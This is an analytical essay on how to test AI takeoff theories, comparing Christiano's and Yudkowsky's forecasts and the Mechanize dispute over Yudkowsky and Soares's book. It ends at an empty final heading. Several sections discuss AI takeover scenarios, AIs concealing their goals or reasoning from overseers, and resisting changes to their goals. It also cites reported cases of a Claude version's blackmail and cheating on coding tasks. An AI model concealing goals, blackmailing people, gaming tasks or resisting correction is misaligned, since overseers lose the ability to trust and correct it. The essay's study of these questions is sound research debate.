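# Testing theories of AI takeoff: when resistance to falsification is a fault, and how to tell whether a theory constrains its predictions

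## What takeoff theories claim and what it means to test one

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since the 1960s, researchers have proposed theories about how long that period would last and how much warning people would get. Critics often complain that no outcome could count against a given theory.

Suppose that two people expect the same next five years of AI and opposite endings. What could show either of them wrong?

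In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. In July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they failed to find any. Both camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on all the main benchmarks (standardised tests of AI ability) by 2027 or 2028. Nobody in either camp would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Their longer-term forecasts differed. The *AI 2027* forecasters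 thought it more likely than not that AI would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to go on outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

When AI reaches a benchmark on schedule, the result doesn't favor either camp. Each camp has still made a claim that could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if anyone builds and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so full automation followed by years of ordinary progress would be hard to reconcile with its forecast. But both tests fall mostly after the years on which the two camps agree.

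### What "fast" and "slow" measure

Takeoff speed matters because it determines what preparation can achieve. A gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. A sudden one would require people to finish the safety work beforehand, without trial and error.

But writers define these labels differently. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses "slow" for something much quicker. He means that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years,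 while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Two people who both expect a slow takeoff can therefore differ tenfold about how long it will last.

A fast takeoff lasts days to months and gives little warning in economic figures. A gradual takeoff, which much of the literature calls "slow", spreads over years and has large visible effects before the most powerful systems exist.

### Four families of theory

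The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the runaway result an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks there are thresholds at which a small change in design can unlock ability across many fields at once. His evidence is that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of the impact. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and runs away at 1.001. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their debate, Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to grow by about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

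Gradualists deny that there will be such a gap. The economist Robin Hanson, debating Yudkowsky in 2008, expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Christiano's version, from 2018, is faster and rests on a different argument. He reasons that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have AI that is merely very powerful, and it will already be changing the economy. He answers the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for a long time. AI companies look for usefulness directly, so they should find such improvements early. On this view, AI has large effects sooner than it would if takeoff were sudden.

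Growth models estimate takeoff speed from the economics of research. Tom Davidson's model, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, puts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a narrower case, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Better AI does better research, but further discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Forethought estimated that software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing. In its model, this means that progress accelerates even as discoveries get harder, and that systems able to automate all of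 AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, but it does require ways around the limited computing power for experiments and the months that a training run can take. Forethought claims only that plausible ways exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the bottleneck is outside the laboratory. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, trace a path from new methods to products, then to early adoption, and then to adaptation by the wider society. A language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and people building simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limits. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design, so they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project,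 which published *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that the speed limits are strict in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

These families overlap. The *AI 2027* authors, for instance, expect continuous progress, as gradualists do, and also a sharp acceleration once research is automatic.

### What it takes to refute a prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out something people could observe. One of his favourite examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers could check this during the eclipse of 1919, and finding no bending would have counted heavily against the theory. The claim "AI will take off fast some day" fails Popper's standard because no amount of waiting can contradict it. "AI will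 not take off fast before 2040" meets the standard, since a fast takeoff before that date would show it to be false.

Yudkowsky's view of takeoff passes too, at least in principle. A few years of 19% growth, with nothing stranger before them, would contradict it. But critics usually want more. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise a related claim by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, that superintelligent AI built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. They ask for testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and call a theory that offers none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual superintelligence. Popper's criterion does not specify how early a theory's predictions must be testable.

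A theory yields no prediction on its own. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are extra premises about the instruments or the circumstances. When the prediction fails, logic alone does not settle whether to drop the theory or one of the assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this difficulty before Popper wrote, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it.

Christiano's criterion, that output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, follows from "AI improves smoothly" only if regulators let people use the weaker systems and those systems do not hide what they can do. Yudkowsky doubts both. The criterion also requires an assumption about pace. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI might remain too small a part of the economy to show up in output until it is about to transform everything. A reply to the post tests this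 idea with a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output grows at 3% a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces about as much as people do. Over the four years before that, the economy grows about 2.2-fold, so Christiano's criterion holds.

Changing only the growth rate of AI output can make the prediction fail. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only about an eighth of what people do, and the economy has grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years. Yet AI output has risen by the same factor every year, without a jump. Someone who believed in smooth progress could keep that belief and blame the failed prediction on the assumption about pace, and in this example they would be right.

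Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to test. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. After his debate with Yudkowsky, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put 69% on the four-year doubling coming first. A fast takeoff would not strictly refute either forecast, since events with a 30% chance often happen. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days marked 70%, but takeoff will happen at most once. A single outcome can still make some forecasters more credible than others. If one person had given a fast takeoff a 30% chance and another 5%, its arrival would shift the odds sixfold towards the person who said 30%.

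### Theories, models, scenarios and forecasts

People aim the charge of unfalsifiability at several kinds of thing, and it means something different for each.

A theory, in the narrow sense, is a mechanism, such as Yudkowsky's thresholds or Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion. To call it unfalsifiable is to claim that the mechanism could produce any course of events. Both of these theories are partly protected from evidence about AI's progress. Yudkowsky guarantees that, whatever form a fast takeoff takes, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, so he does not count a smooth record to date against his theory. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They are consistent about this, and tell readers who adopted their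 view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it. In both cases the protection follows from the mechanism itself, but it also means that results about what AI can do, which are the most plentiful evidence, cannot support either theory much.

A model consists of equations with parameters, and a modeller could adjust the parameters until the model gives the desired answer. Forethought's survey of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient contains doubling times from 25 days, for systems that play the game Dota, to 16 months, for training image recognition. For language models, Forethought chose about six months by taking the midpoint between an estimate of eight months and one of roughly four. That choice seems reasonable, and Forethought made it openly. But if the model's output turned out wrong, one could blame either the equations or the six-month estimate.

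A scenario is a single detailed story, and it has nearly the opposite problem. Almost any scenario is wrong in some detail, so refuting one is easy and proves little. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific story lets people work through what might happen, even when that story is unlikely. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that readers treat whichever example he sketches as essential to his whole outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which the *AI 2027* team considers a deficiency.

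A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, usually with a date. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, three of the *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, meaning that each thought it equally likely to arrive before or after their date. If 2027 ends without strong AGI, the story will be wrong about its central event, but this will be only weak evidence against those three forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. If that prediction fails, much of their theory could still hold, because they consider its core to be the causal account of how technology spreads. A critic therefore has to decide whether they are testing a story, a forecast or a causal account before calling it unfalsifiable.

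The first step in testing a takeoff theory is to ask whether its resistance to refutation is a fault. The next steps are to write down what the theory rules out, measure how much that is, and find which data or assumptions produce its answer. The remaining steps are to compare the theory with a rival on questions that both sides accept in advance, judge any later revisions, and decide what to do if the deciding evidence would arrive too late.

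## When resistance to falsification is a fault and when it is not

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of what AIs will want "functionally unfalsifiable". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not give it the goals its makers intended. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. They expect AIs to acquire preferences that are just as hard to foresee, and to kill everyone in pursuit of them.

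Barnett and colleagues expect a theory of how training shapes goals to make predictions about the AI systems people already use, because such a theory covers every trained system. They compare doubts about friendly chatbots to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies fit both kindness and a plot to poison everyone, and a suspicious person could keep pointing that out forever. But the suspicion deserves little weight without some specific sign of a plot.

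### Where takeoff speed comes in

One step in the book's argument depends on a claim about takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an earlier period, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, from a later one, when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the later one.

Barnett and colleagues ask why the line should be so sharp. They point out that no one can simply switch Microsoft off, yet it can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range. Engineers could then watch systems that resist control in some circumstances but not others, and correct what goes wrong. If takeoff is gradual in this way, a theory of misalignment should make many predictions about these intermediate systems, and failing to make them would be a weakness.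 But if takeoff lasts a few weeks, there may be hardly any such systems to make predictions about.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that speed matters much. They write that someone who tried to enslave dragons would eventually get roasted whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow-growing ones would be easier to tame. S.K. gives a better defence in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong. S.K. points to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI through a series of versions. One version acquires the wrong goals, and nobody notices because people can no longer read its reasoning. The company learns of the problem only when a later version turns against it.

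That story is fiction, but it shows that gradual progress is not enough for people to learn by trial and error, because they also have to be able to see the errors. So a theorist can expect little warning either because takeoff is fast or because AIs conceal their goals, and disproving the first reason does not disprove the second. A Lawfare review of the book treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question, along with how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend (alignment) and whether a misaligned AI would win.

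### Claims without a deadline

The claim "AI will take off fast some day" fails Popper's standard because of its logical form. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains this with Popper's example of swans. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that at least one swan is some other colour, since the next one might be. Any claim that something will eventually happen has the second form, and its denial has the first. A prediction of fast takeoff with no date therefore can't be refuted, while a denial that it will ever happen can be, however honest the person making either claim is.

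Time passing without a takeoff can still count against the prediction, if the person making it assigns probabilities to dates. Suppose someone is 90% confident of a fast takeoff within 30 years, with each year equally likely, and gives the remaining 10% to its never happening. Twenty years without one rule out 60 of the 90 percentage points. That leaves 30 points for takeoff and 10 for never, so their confidence should fall to 75%. After 27 years it should be a little under half. Because confidence falls slowly for a long time and then steeply, a believer can honestly report high confidence for most of the period, but it would be less honest to restart the 30 years each year.

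Some sceptics draw a stronger conclusion from the swans. Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperian" for these sceptics, who use Popper's asymmetry to put the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis they dislike. His example is a dispute with two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, over whether superintelligence is within reach of human technology by 2100. By his account, they treated a design for superintelligence as a black swan. They held that until someone builds one, the hypothesis that it is out of reach stands, and arguments to the contrary show only a "mere logical possibility".

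Häggström replies that an enthusiast could make the same argument in reverse. The enthusiast would say that if superintelligence is unattainable, there must be an obstacle, such as a proof that no method of finding it beats blind search through an astronomically large space of designs. The hypothesis that superintelligence is attainable would then stand until someone exhibits the obstacle. Häggström thinks both arguments are arbitrary. Exactly one of the hypotheses is true, and neither is obvious enough to be accepted by default.

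When a third person asked whether even a small chance might deserve attention given the stakes, Dubhashi compared it to the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström objected that physicists have worked out in detail why that chance is tiny, and that nobody has done the same for AI.

His argument gives both sides an equal burden of proof, but that doesn't make their claims equally probable. "Takeoff will last less than three months" covers a narrow range of possible futures, so a sceptic can reasonably start by giving it a low probability. The sceptic should state that starting probability and explain it, so that the other side can argue with it. But the fact that a claim is unfalsifiable is no evidence that it is false. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one, so if no observation before 2040 could lower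 the probability of the claim, none could raise the probability of its denial. A rule that lowered the probability of every untestable claim would have to lower both, and they would then no longer add up to one.

### Untested against what?

An observation can only separate two theories that gave it different probabilities. Suppose three people are watching a river rise towards a levee. The first predicts that the river will stop rising, the second that it will keep rising and the levee will hold, and the third that it will keep rising and the levee will break. Each further centimetre counts against the first prediction but does not help decide between the other two. If the second person objects that the third's prediction is unfalsifiable, the third can make the same objection to the second's.

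Defenders of Yudkowsky often reply that he expected very powerful AI when many people thought it impossible or centuries away. Progress since then supports him against those people, but not against his present opponents, who also expect powerful AI but think that engineers will keep it under control. The lack of a decisive test between him and these opponents doesn't count in their favour either.

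The two sides in the Mechanize dispute disagree about whether their predictions match. The online supplement to the book includes a page called *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which compares an AI that deeply wants to help with an AI whose stranger drives merely happen to line up with helping. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both would be helpful in ordinary use. If so, millions of pleasant conversations support neither theory. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they wrote in late 2025 that people rarely if ever do. S.K. replies that no AI known at the time could have taken over or survived without human help, so even a hostile one had nothing to gain by trying. That explains the absence of attempts fairly well, but it explains the absence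 of careless talk about them less well, unless one adds that hostile AIs would also be discreet. Yudkowsky and Soares could have prevented much of this argument by writing down beforehand what their theory implied for chatbots.

Two theories' predictions can also overlap without matching. Suppose a gradualist gives a 90% chance to smooth progress through 2030, while a believer in fast takeoff thinks the years before the jump could look like anything and gives smooth progress a 50% chance. Smooth progress would shift the odds towards the gradualist by a factor of 1.8, and jumpy progress would shift them towards fast takeoff by a factor of 5. The believer in fast takeoff risks less than the gradualist, but should still concede a little ground if progress stays smooth. They could concede nothing only if they thought smooth progress was just as likely on their own view as on the gradualist's.

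### Knowing the end without knowing the way

Yudkowsky also answers critics who ask for predictions about the next few years by arguing that the end of a process can be easier to foresee than the steps. The blogger Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls a passage on this one of the book's best. Nobody can predict which lottery numbers a person will choose or which will be drawn, but it is very safe to predict that the person won't win. Similarly, an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody could work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later.

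These examples are sound, and they show that a forecast of the distant future isn't always less reliable than a forecast of next year. But both rely on a long record of similar cases. Lotteries publish their odds and hold draws every week, and people have watched a great deal of ice melt, so the forecaster has good reason to be confident about this ticket and this ice cube.

Forecasts of an endpoint usually imply something about the time before it. A climate scientist who forecasts the average temperature in 2100 has to say something about 2050, but doesn't have to predict the weather next Tuesday. Similarly, it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky which company will release which model, but more reasonable to ask what his theory says we should observe before the outcome he forecasts.

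A radioactive atom is the clearest example of a process that gives no warning. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, yet the chance that it lasts an hour is one half multiplied by itself 60 times, or about one in a billion billion. Its decay within the hour is therefore almost certain even though nothing signals it beforehand, which is the combination the theory of sudden doom requires. But physicists know the half-life from observing enormous numbers of atoms of the same kind, and we have no such observations of other civilisations building superintelligence.

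Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a substitute for the evidence that physicists get from other atoms, and they rely mainly on evolution. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training an AI adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think that training is closer to how a brain learns, and that people brought up in a culture that condemns lending at interest quite predictably come to condemn it. The lottery and the ice cube show that an endpoint can be predictable, but whether this one is depends on how good the comparison with evolution is.

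The reply is also a weaker defense of a theory of takeoff than of a theory of doom. A theory of fast takeoff includes claims about the path, such as that AI will become far more capable than people within months and with little warning in economic figures, and not just the claim that it will eventually get there. Someone who argues that paths are unpredictable therefore undermines their own confidence in a fast takeoff as well as other people's confidence in a gradual one.

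On another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows which change let humans pull away from other animals, so nobody can look at a present-day AI and tell how near it is to a similar threshold. They add that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, since AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. This uncertainty is a good reason not to expect them to name a date, and an equally good reason not to be very sure that a threshold lies ahead.

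### Four ways to escape refutation

People call a theory unfalsifiable in at least four situations, and the theorist is to blame for only two of them.

In the worst case, the claim is empty. "Takeoff will be fast unless something slows it down" is true whatever happens, so neither time nor better measurement could test it. An argument that lists many separate routes to disaster isn't necessarily empty, even though its author can point to another route whenever a critic rules one out. Aircraft engineers also keep long lists of things that can go wrong, and each fault they eliminate makes a crash less likely. Readers sometimes suspect that such an argument is empty, and they are right if the author's overall confidence stays the same however many routes are ruled out.

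A claim can also have content and still be too vague to test. Yudkowsky and Soares collected six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's Grok, and wrote that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues called all six distinctly human, pointing out, for example, that Hitler was antisemitic. S.K. countered with GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is harder to find in people. Neither side had stated in advance what would count as alien or human, so both could cite the same list as evidence. This is a fault, but the claim's proponents can fix it by defining their terms before they look at the next case.

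Sometimes a claim is clear but cannot be tested until much later. The delay is due to the world and the instruments people have, so it is not a fault in the theory. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth travels round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the course of a year, but astronomers needed better telescopes to measure such a shift and did not manage it until 1838. The theory was no less true in the meantime. Häggström's hypotheses about 2100 and Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year forecast about jobs also face a late test. The theorist still has a duty to look for consequences that can be tested earlier, as astronomers did for the moving Earth.

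The hardest case is a claim that can be tested only by the disaster it predicts. Some predictions of disaster can be tested safely on a small scale. Physicists could explode one atomic bomb in a desert and work out what hundreds would do to cities. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that is small enough to be safe and still shows what a large one would do. If no safe test exists, that is not the theorist's fault. People who expect no disaster have the same problem, because their theory will pass every test before the decisive one, even if it is false. What people should do when a theory can't be tested safely is a separate question from whether the theory is sound.

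Still, a theorist can claim this excuse too easily. The lack of warning should follow from the theory's mechanism, as it does if takeoff is very fast or if AIs hide their goals. If someone predicts warning signs, doesn't find them, and only then says there would never have been any, they are using the excuse to avoid a test the theory has already failed. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this over language models. That accusation is about how Yudkowsky and Soares revised their views, and it needs its own evidence.

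### What is left of the charge

Suppose a takeoff theory is clear, and its test comes late for reasons its author can't control. A critic can still ask where the author's confidence comes from, since it hasn't come from observation.

Confidence in a theory can reasonably come from logic rather than observation, as it does in mathematics. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader said that arguments about AI risk often have to be logical, because the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in weaker systems, critics dismiss the result as artificial. Both points are fair. But a logical argument justifies only as much confidence in its conclusion as we can have in its premises, and premises about what training does to a network are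 empirical. Someone who was 80% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of the three questions in the Lawfare review, and who treated them as independent, would be only 51% sure of all three. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the answers are linked or that disaster could happen in other ways, but those claims would need support too.

A critic can also check whether the author applies the same standard to early evidence for and against the theory. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites misbehaving chatbots as support for the theory but also describes language models as "noisy sources of evidence". Barnett and colleagues treat the second statement as a way of dodging the friendly behaviour that most users see. The supplement can appear to count the bad results and discard the good ones.

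That criticism is partly unfair. Companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whether its drives were strange or kind, and its friendliness is weak evidence either way. Misbehaviour that persists despite that training could be stronger evidence. Suppose that serious misconduct under unusual pressure has an 80% chance of occurring if AIs have alien drives and a 20% chance if they are easy to make nice. Finding it would multiply the odds in favour of alien drives by four, while friendly small talk would hardly change them. It is therefore consistent to give the misconduct much more weight than the small talk.

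But anyone who cites the misconduct has to accept in advance that, on the same numbers, a search under the same pressure that found none would shift the odds fourfold the other way. They also have to consider how hard people looked. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the most examples come from Claude because Anthropic is the only company setting up the relevant experiments. If so, the length of the list partly reflects how much Anthropic searched, and the rate of misconduct per test would be better evidence.

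Another of their caveats weakens their argument more. They warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because a new method may replace today's or because AIs may rewrite themselves. This applies equally to good and bad behaviour. If whatever drives a present-day chatbot may vanish before superintelligence arrives, then Grok's outbursts are no more informative about superintelligence than a polite answer is. The stronger the caveat, the weaker the six cases are as evidence about superintelligence, and vice versa.

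Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They count everyday good behaviour as direct evidence about the theory, but set aside what AIs do under jailbreaking (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) because superintelligent AIs won't operate in environments where inputs are chosen to make them fail. They may be right about that, but they also offer the growing obedience of chatbots from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that engineers can make AI safe by trial and error. To take the same risk of being proved wrong that they ask Yudkowsky and Soares to take, they would have to say what kind of misbehaviour, in which systems, would show that trial and error was failing.

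Someone who believes in fast takeoff and regards years of smooth progress as uninformative can't present a sudden leap on some benchmark as confirmation.

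## Stating what a theory forbids

A theorist can prevent many of these arguments by writing down, before the evidence comes in, what would count against the theory. A usable statement specifies what will be measured, the date, the threshold, the auxiliary assumptions that connect the theory to that threshold, and the outcome that would count against the theory. If any of these is missing, two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who was right.

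Christiano's forecast about the chipmaker Nvidia, made in September 2021 during his debate with Yudkowsky, shows how easily a forecaster can leave out a deadline and a threshold. He thought Nvidia was selling its processors at a tenfold markup because it was so far ahead, and that the markup would shrink as companies such as Google caught up. That gives a measure and an assumption. But when Yudkowsky asked over what period, Christiano didn't say, and he never said how far the markup would have to fall. He had already lost a version of this bet. Over the previous year, the chip companies he held instead had risen 50% and Nvidia 70%. He said this only made him like the bet more for the following year. Without a deadline, the forecast could survive any number of such years, though keeping the bet may have been sound investing.

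The two men spent several sessions that month trying to do better for takeoff itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, joined them for some of this work.

### What Christiano's formula rules out

Christiano's formula is that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. The measure and thresholds are clear, and the formula would be false if output doubled within one year before it had ever doubled within four. It fixes the order of the two events but gives no date for either.

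Adding a date to the formula allows an earlier test. If someone accepts the formula and expects the first one-year doubling to begin in January 2030, the four-year doubling has to start by January 2026. If output then grows by only 3% in 2026, it has to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years. After a second year of 3% growth, the last two years would need about 37% each, and after a third, the final year would need 83%. The prediction would look implausible well before 2030, and this person would have to give up either the date or the formula. The same slow years would not count against someone who expects the one-year doubling in 2050.

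Yudkowsky looked for a different, earlier test by asking Christiano to name the least impressive thing that could not happen before the four-year doubling. Christiano answered that, strictly, the formula excludes only things that would themselves have made the economy double in four years, and that even those could happen at the start of the doubling. But he volunteered two things he didn't expect to come first: prototype factories that build further factories in under two years, and automated researchers that can do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input.

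The second example is more useful because checking it doesn't require statistics on world output. It also shows why thresholds need to be defined carefully. AI agents now run many such experiments with little help, and the world economy has not doubled in four years. Whether the example already contradicts Christiano's view depends on which experiments he meant and how much help counts as human input.

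Yudkowsky himself closed one more gap in the formula. If AI killed everyone in an afternoon, there would be no output figures for that year to show whether the formula had failed. He proposed that an AI consuming the solar system within days should count as the first one-year doubling. On that reading, he called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. The two men therefore disagree completely about a clear statement. But as Christiano pointed out about a similar bet on growth, Yudkowsky could not win it until doom.

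### What Yudkowsky's mainline rules out

In the future that Yudkowsky calls his "mainline", the economy grows by roughly 5% a year until the sudden end. (The 5% is loose, since Christiano noted that actual growth had been nearer 3 or 4%.) This forecast rules out a great deal, although it can sound like a refusal to predict anything before the end. The economy would have to carry on as usual while AI approached the point of ending the world.

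Yudkowsky's theory rules out the four-year doubling. He also accepted that a single year of 10% growth would look like the start of what Christiano predicted, provided the growth clearly came from AI spreading through the economy and not from a rebound after a pandemic. He said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including the mining, the chips and the solar panels, Christiano's view would clearly be right and his own wrong. He doubted that, before the world ended, AI would do all AI research or pass a full Turing test, in which capable people who have practised try to tell it from a human. Chatbots have since fooled people in short conversations, but that is an easier test. The full test wouldn't have distinguished the two views anyway, because Christiano didn't expect an AI to pass it before the four-year doubling. If an AI passed while the economy grew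 as usual and the world went on, both men would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky distinguished what he expected from what he ruled out. He said his model "does not forbid" AI from producing 10% growth while more dangerous systems are still some way off. The distinction is fair, but he gave no probability for that outcome, so nobody can say how much a year of such growth would count against his model.

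His forecast of flat growth depends heavily on the assumption that regulators and slow-moving companies would keep weaker AI systems, even impressive ones, from having much effect on the economy. He argued that companies can already design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would gain little. He said the same about houses, aircraft and self-driving cars that cope with 99% of situations. Cotra objected that very large gains could come in industries with little regulation and no retail customers, such as computer hardware, software, manufacturing and logistics.

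Yudkowsky excluded much less about how long takeoff would last. Cotra thought Christiano considered a two-hour gap between subhuman and superhuman AI impossible and a two-year gap likely, whereas Yudkowsky's attitude was "who knows" across the whole range. Christiano therefore takes nearly all the risk of being proved wrong about the length of takeoff, but both take a good deal of risk in their forecasts of world output.

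| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | World output | World output |
| Date | None | None |
| Threshold | A doubling in four years comes before any doubling in one | Growth stays near 5% a year until the end |
| Main assumptions | Companies invest heavily in every promising route to powerful AI, and people put weaker systems to use | Regulation and slow adoption hold back weaker systems, and the decisive system crosses its threshold quickly |
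| Outcome that counts against it | A one-year doubling or an AI takeover with no four-year doubling before it | A four-year doubling, or clear signs that AI is starting one |

### Where the terms broke down

The two men had trouble replacing world output with something closer to AI research. Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed at which people and AI together make further AI progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

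Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow AI program laid out a new chip, and researchers using the chip wrote a paper in one month that would otherwise have taken two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice.

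The question about editors can decide the outcome. Suppose AI does four fifths of the research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest at its old pace. A 100-day project then takes 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the same project takes 55 days and research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. That misses Christiano's mark, even though the AI does its share of the work just as fast as before.

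Yudkowsky then asked whether an intelligence explosion would be impossible if a human gatekeeper always remained the main bottleneck, since the doubling could then never happen. Christiano answered that in that case he would have been wrong. He added that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. He thus stated an auxiliary assumption in advance, as the procedure requires. His forecast of a gradual takeoff depends on people using AI for research roughly as soon as it helps.

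They also disagreed about whether AI progress has a speed that anyone can measure. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Yudkowsky asked. Christiano suggested tracking either the computation needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of the results achieved with fixed resources. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. Better definitions can't solve that problem, because two people may agree on a number and on what it will be next year while one of them still thinks it has nothing to do with takeoff.

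Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that the conditions in Christiano's story could come true in many ways without leading to its conclusion. His example was a world in which things start to feel crazy in the AI field in 2025 and everyone dies less than four years later, before the economy has doubled. Christiano replied that they would have to be very careful about what "crazy" meant. Yudkowsky pictured people glancing around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, while Christiano meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

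Yudkowsky also argued that the world could invest a trillion dollars in AI and still be destroyed by an odd prototype outside the main line of investment, much as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had little to do with most of the money then going into transport. Christiano replied that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off. This claim addresses their real disagreement more directly than predictions about world output do, but nobody knows how to measure how long a system would take to improve explosively if it hasn't already done so.

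Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model seemed to predict crazy things at the end but none before then, so he could not tell what it prohibited.

### The boom that Yudkowsky called prohibited

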